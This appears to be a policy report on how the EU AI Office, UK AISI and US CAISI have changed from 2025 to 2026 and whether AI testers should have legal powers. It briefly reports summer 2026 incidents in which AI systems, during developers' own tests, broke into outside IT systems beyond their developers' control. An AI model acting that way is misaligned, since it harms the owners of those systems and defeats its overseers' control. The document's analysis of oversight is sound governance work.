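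By asking questions, the Office would learn how many earlier incidents there were, when the managers heard about them, and why nobody filed a report. An engineer would not learn this from testing the new environment. The Commission can demand answers and fine a company for a false one.

The Office could also have tested the models itself from August, but there is no public sign that it had done so by early December. Much of the public technical work came from outside the Office and the safety institutes. Bastians and Herbosch refer readers to OpenAI's account and to the non-profit METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August, two days after the Office sent its first questions.

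Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk. Such cooperation would help with the incidents, for example. The Office could ask an institute to check a precaution described in a company's reply, provided the company agreed or the Commission appointed the institute's staff as outside experts.

### Pressure to act, and pressure to hold back

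Researchers and civil society groups wanted the Commission to act quickly once it had its powers. In July they wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen, urging them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She said it could start with cyber risks but should not ignore biological risks merely because there had been no visible warning.

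By her six-month measure, the Commission still had some time in December. It had spent four months asking questions, and a case in January would fall just within the six months. Four months is also quick for the Commission, which often takes years over competition cases.

The Future Society and others were more impatient in a November open letter to EU leaders. They argued that AI systems had already attacked European IT systems in incidents where developers lost control. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market.

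President Trump, however, had warned in July that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so the Commission had to expect a similar response if it fined them. Uuk cites a New York Times report from September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. The report concerned new rules rather than enforcement of existing ones, so it is only weak evidence that American pressure slowed the two cases.

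The Commission publicly insisted that it did not need new rules. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Benifei agreed that the Office had the legal powers, but told Soares that the Commission had to give it the political backing, money and expertise to act immediately.

Von der Leyen was also trying to work with the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay in September calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. In her State of the Union speech, von der Leyen said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Her plan gave the Commission a reason to stay on good terms with two companies it might soon have to charge with breaking the law.

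Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Officials in Brussels hoped that a weaker Trump would make a global agreement on AI easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The election did less to protect the Commission from trade retaliation if it fined an American company, because retaliation would still be mostly the president's decision.

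## The institutes' changed mandates and the argument over legal powers, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Like Biden when he issued the order, Trump did not need a vote in Congress. The revocation ended the mandatory part of the arrangement, which required developers to report their red-teaming results to the government. It did not end the voluntary testing or close the American institute, which the Commerce Department had set up by its own decision.

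Elizabeth Kelly left the institute a few weeks later. By June, both countries had given their institutes new names and partly new jobs.

### Britain drops "safety"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the changes "the logical next step" towards responsible AI, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Ten days later he told Parliament that the government could not achieve its plans for growth through AI without reducing the risks (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

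The new mandate gave more weight to crime and national security. The institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* presented the partnership with the laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of advanced AI. That may be right, but the laboratory also employs experts on chemical and biological weapons, and UK AISI needs such experts to test whether a model could help someone make such weapons.

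The clearest loss was the institute's work on bias, one of its original subjects. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* complained that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias and doubted that anyone else would take over the work.

The institute still had no legal powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give it binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators". This approach works for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it would not have helped much with the break-ins of summer 2026, because they happened during developers' own tests.

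Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), "scattered responsibility for technology policy across government". He abolished the department that UK AISI belonged to. A British prime minister can reorganise departments without first passing a law. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the abolished department had still not been assigned elsewhere, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

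### From AISI to CAISI and back towards control

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that senators were looking that same week for a way to block state AI regulation for ten years.

CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Commerce Department also asked it to compare American models with foreign rivals' models, look for backdoors in foreign models, and protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. CAISI's new list of tasks left out authenticating AI-generated content, which had been part of the original plan.

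CAISI now had the task of resisting foreign regulation, but it also belonged to an international network with the AI Office, a foreign regulator of American companies. The Office therefore had less reason to expect CAISI's help with a case against OpenAI.

By the end of 2026 the administration had moved in the other direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It adds that a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalise what the administration was already doing. Within two years, developers had gone from a federal reporting duty to almost no federal duties and then to something close to a licensing system, without Congress passing a law on their models.

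A president can therefore tighten control as quickly as remove it. People who want stricter oversight might welcome tighter control in December 2026, but they have no way to make it last.

### How hard is it to change the Office?

The AI Act sets out the AI Office's duties, so removing one requires an amendment, which the Commission must propose and Parliament and the Council must approve. Renaming the Office would not be enough. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, which is fast for the EU but gave those affected time to object. The Omnibus also left the Office with more duties than before.

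These duties have more legal protection than the jobs of the people who carry them out. The Commission created the Office by its own decision, and it could reorganise the safety unit or leave its posts empty without amending the Act.

The Commission can also enforce slowly. The Act allows it to fine a company but does not oblige it to, so if it feared American tariffs, it could keep sending requests for information for years. Outsiders would find this harder to spot than a revoked order. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent questions in three separate months and had not announced a formal case, a record that could reflect either care or reluctance.

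### The British bill that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. By October 2026 it had not introduced a bill, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by then.

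On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for legislation. It found that many regulators dealt with some of AI's harms but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). It also thought developers were too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. It wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

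The committee's main examples were sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition, and the profiling of prisoners and workers. A regulator designed for those problems would do a lot of useful work, some of it on subjects removed from UK AISI's remit in 2025, but it might never need to test an unreleased model for hacking skills.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises UK AISI and lists ten gaps in the arrangements around it. Among other things, Britain has no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The committee also wanted controls on how developers train models and use them internally, which would cover the kind of testing that went wrong in the summer.

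Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. On 30 November he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he planned to seek this agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended this order on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed its own law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

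Reynolds has a point about Britain's limited reach. The business committee itself noted that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by staying out of it. But the EU has had binding duties since 2025, and most of the leading American developers have signed its code of practice rather than leave. Britain had no such law in September 2026, and Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first.

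The government's conduct does not entirely fit the argument either. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament accepts the clause, Britain could get a right of access to models through a cybersecurity law while still waiting for its AI bill. Ministers would probably want UK AISI's staff to do the testing, since few others in government could.

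### The American bills

Members of Congress have been trying to put the American institute into law since at least 2024, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and others attempted it through a spending bill, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*. In 2026 CAISI still existed only because Lutnick had created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

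The Great American AI Act, a House draft circulated in June 2026, would have changed that. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI says CAISI would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year and get a "quasi-regulatory role". The $100 million is ten times the US AI safety institute's 2024 budget.

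Under this draft, CAISI would license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to examine the developers. The Washington Examiner reported a penalty of $1 million per violation. That amount is negligible for a company the size of Google, so the threat of bad publicity would probably matter more.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later revised the bill, and by December Obernolte had not signed on to the new version.

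Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced their own bill on 24 September. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, whose backers include one Republican, followed around the start of December.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | What it would do with CAISI |
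|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verifiers | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | In the June draft behind it, CAISI licenses the verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Not settled; a new regulator would join it in the same department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release | CAISI could limit how fast models improve and require human oversight |
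| Schatz-Warner bill | An AI Safety Board would evaluate risks | Fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day | No stated role; the board's work would overlap with CAISI's |

The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI the most. Hashim and colleagues think the power to limit how fast models improve would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI's staff currently need a company's permission even to test a model before release.

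MONITOR and the Schatz-Warner bill would both put a new regulator in the department where CAISI's testers already work, but they leave CAISI's role unsettled. Congress could build the regulator out of CAISI or keep CAISI as the regulator's laboratory. If it did neither, two sets of officials from the same department might ask a developer for the same model.

The Schatz-Warner fine sounds large, but a single violation that lasted a whole year would cost a company at most:

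365 × $250,000 = about $91 million

Alphabet's maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is roughly a hundred times as much. A company that broke several rules at once would pay more.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to stop a model would take effect almost immediately, which deals with the worst part of the delay. But the secretary would need evidence to use them, and CAISI would still be collecting it under voluntary agreements.

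None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump can still veto bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts voluntary testing with CAISI among the "building blocks" that already exist. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder.

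### The case for testers without powers

Supporters of separation often begin by arguing that companies are more candid with an institute that can't punish them. The business committee wrote that "voluntary cooperation, and its access to talent" had made UK AISI's work possible, and that Britain must protect both. If a developer's engineers see a model do something strange and don't know what it means, they can show the records to UK AISI and ask. If UK AISI could also fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to read the message first and might advise against sending it. Thurnherr and colleagues noted a related difference, that UK AISI handles companies' confidential information while the AI Office is a regulator.

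The argument is good, but it depends on what companies share. The same committee warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release" or the disclosure of incidents. A company may be much less frank about a fault that would delay a launch than about one it knows how to fix. The EU's code of practice has also already removed some of this privacy for its signatories.

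Another reason is speed, because an institute can change a test in response to something its staff noticed days earlier, and lawmakers cannot act that quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said in a collection of statements on Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He was arguing for a market of private verifiers, but his point applies equally to tests that a government runs.

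A law can leave the tests to a separate document, though, as the AI Act does with a code of practice that its drafters can revise. The slow part of enforcement is giving a company time to answer an accusation. A body without legal powers avoids this delay only because its findings have no legal consequences.

The effect of legal powers on recruitment is harder to judge. Brookings wanted Congress to create a permanent agency with "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts". Researchers may well prefer studying models to preparing legal cases, and UK AISI has hired more easily than the AI Office. But the Office's problems had a lot to do with EU pay scales, citizenship rules and slow procedures, which regulators don't need to have. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, sets its own pay.

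Legal powers could also weaken scientific independence. The AI Security Institute describes itself as "a mission-driven research organisation", and its researchers should be able to publish a result that helps a company as readily as one that harms it. In a regulator, colleagues who have spent a year building a case against the company might not welcome a result that helps it.

UK AISI also runs risky experiments. The AI minister told Parliament that the institute itself had reported some of the summer's incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). If UK AISI were the regulator, it would have to decide whether its own precautions had been good enough while the companies watched how strict it was.

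However, keeping a tester away from enforcement does not make it independent of ministers or industry. Kyle and Lutnick both changed their institutes' work without asking a legislature. Araujo and colleagues found that the early institutes' relationship with companies had been "productively close" but might affect their impartiality.

The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, offers a more cautious reason for keeping the two apart for now. Its *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that a regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed", but that safety standards and the science of AI risks are still at an early stage. This is a fair argument against detailed rules but a weaker one for delaying a right of access, since testers need access to improve the science.

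### The case for giving them powers

The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn UK AISI into an independent regulator "with the authority to regulate, oversee, and enforce safety standards for frontier AI models". It complains that AI companies' commitments remain voluntary. In its American brief, it proposes a similar new agency for the United States, "outside the Department of Commerce".

The simplest argument for this is that a company could no longer refuse access. UK AISI would get to test the next model like Mythos because the law required it, whatever the developer or the White House thought. Its testers could also insist on better terms of access without worrying about whether the company would invite them back.

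With an enforcement power, UK AISI's engineers could also require a fix after a bad test result, instead of only suggesting one. They would understand the problem better than a separate regulator reading their report, and nobody would lose weeks explaining it to the regulator.

Dependence on companies would also fall, though perhaps by less than ControlAI hopes, because a regulator still needs information that only developers have, and its staff may want to work for those developers later. The AI Office, which has had the power to compel companies since August 2026, began by asking them questions.

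Legal powers are also of little use without the staff to exercise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The think tank concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If five companies released models in the same fortnight, some might reach the public before CAISI had finished testing them.

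Removing the deadline would solve this problem, but CAISI could then hold up a harmless model for months because it lacked the staff to review it. Congress would have to provide enough staff with or without a deadline.

In Britain's case, Reynolds also objects that companies might withhold their newest models. ControlAI's proposal seems easier to defend in the United States, where the leading developers have their offices and most of their computers. A British regulator could fine a Californian company but could not send inspectors to San Francisco without American help.

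### One body tests, another acts

A middle position is to have the institute do the testing and a separate regulator decide what to do about the results. The business committee leans towards this. It wanted to protect UK AISI's cooperation with companies, but it thought decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament. The original plan for the institute also allowed for this division, since the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted the institute's research to inform policy and supply tools for regulation.

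Aviation in the United States has separated investigation from regulation for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them. The safety board can subpoena evidence even though it cannot fine an airline. A legislature could similarly give an AI institute the right to test models and leave penalties to another body. This would address the complaint about refused access and keep the testers out of most legal disputes.

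It is hard to decide what the institute should pass on to the regulator. If it passes on everything, companies will treat the testers as part of the regulator and be no more candid with them. But the regulator will mostly get good news if companies can veto what it receives. American law partly solves this problem for aviation by barring people who sue an airline for damages from using the safety board's report as evidence. For AI, the law could require the institute to report any danger above a certain level while keeping informal advice private. Companies would argue about the level, but they would know it before asking for help.

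The split also requires two groups of experts, because the regulator needs staff who understand the institute's results well enough to defend them in court. Good evaluators are scarce, so the regulator would probably start by hiring some from the institute.

The SAFE AI Act has a version of this split, because government staff would test models and the commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release. But CAISI is part of the secretary's department and could itself set limits for developers. If the testers thought a model should be blocked and the secretary wanted it released, they would have to argue against their own boss.

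Under the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, private firms would instead run the tests and the government would supervise them. This would let the government draw on more evaluators than it could hire. The Institute for Security and Technology doubted that it was worth building a testing industry from nothing for roughly five frontier developers, and thought government testing "could be faster and more independent". The trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that outside audits could put companies' trade secrets at risk.
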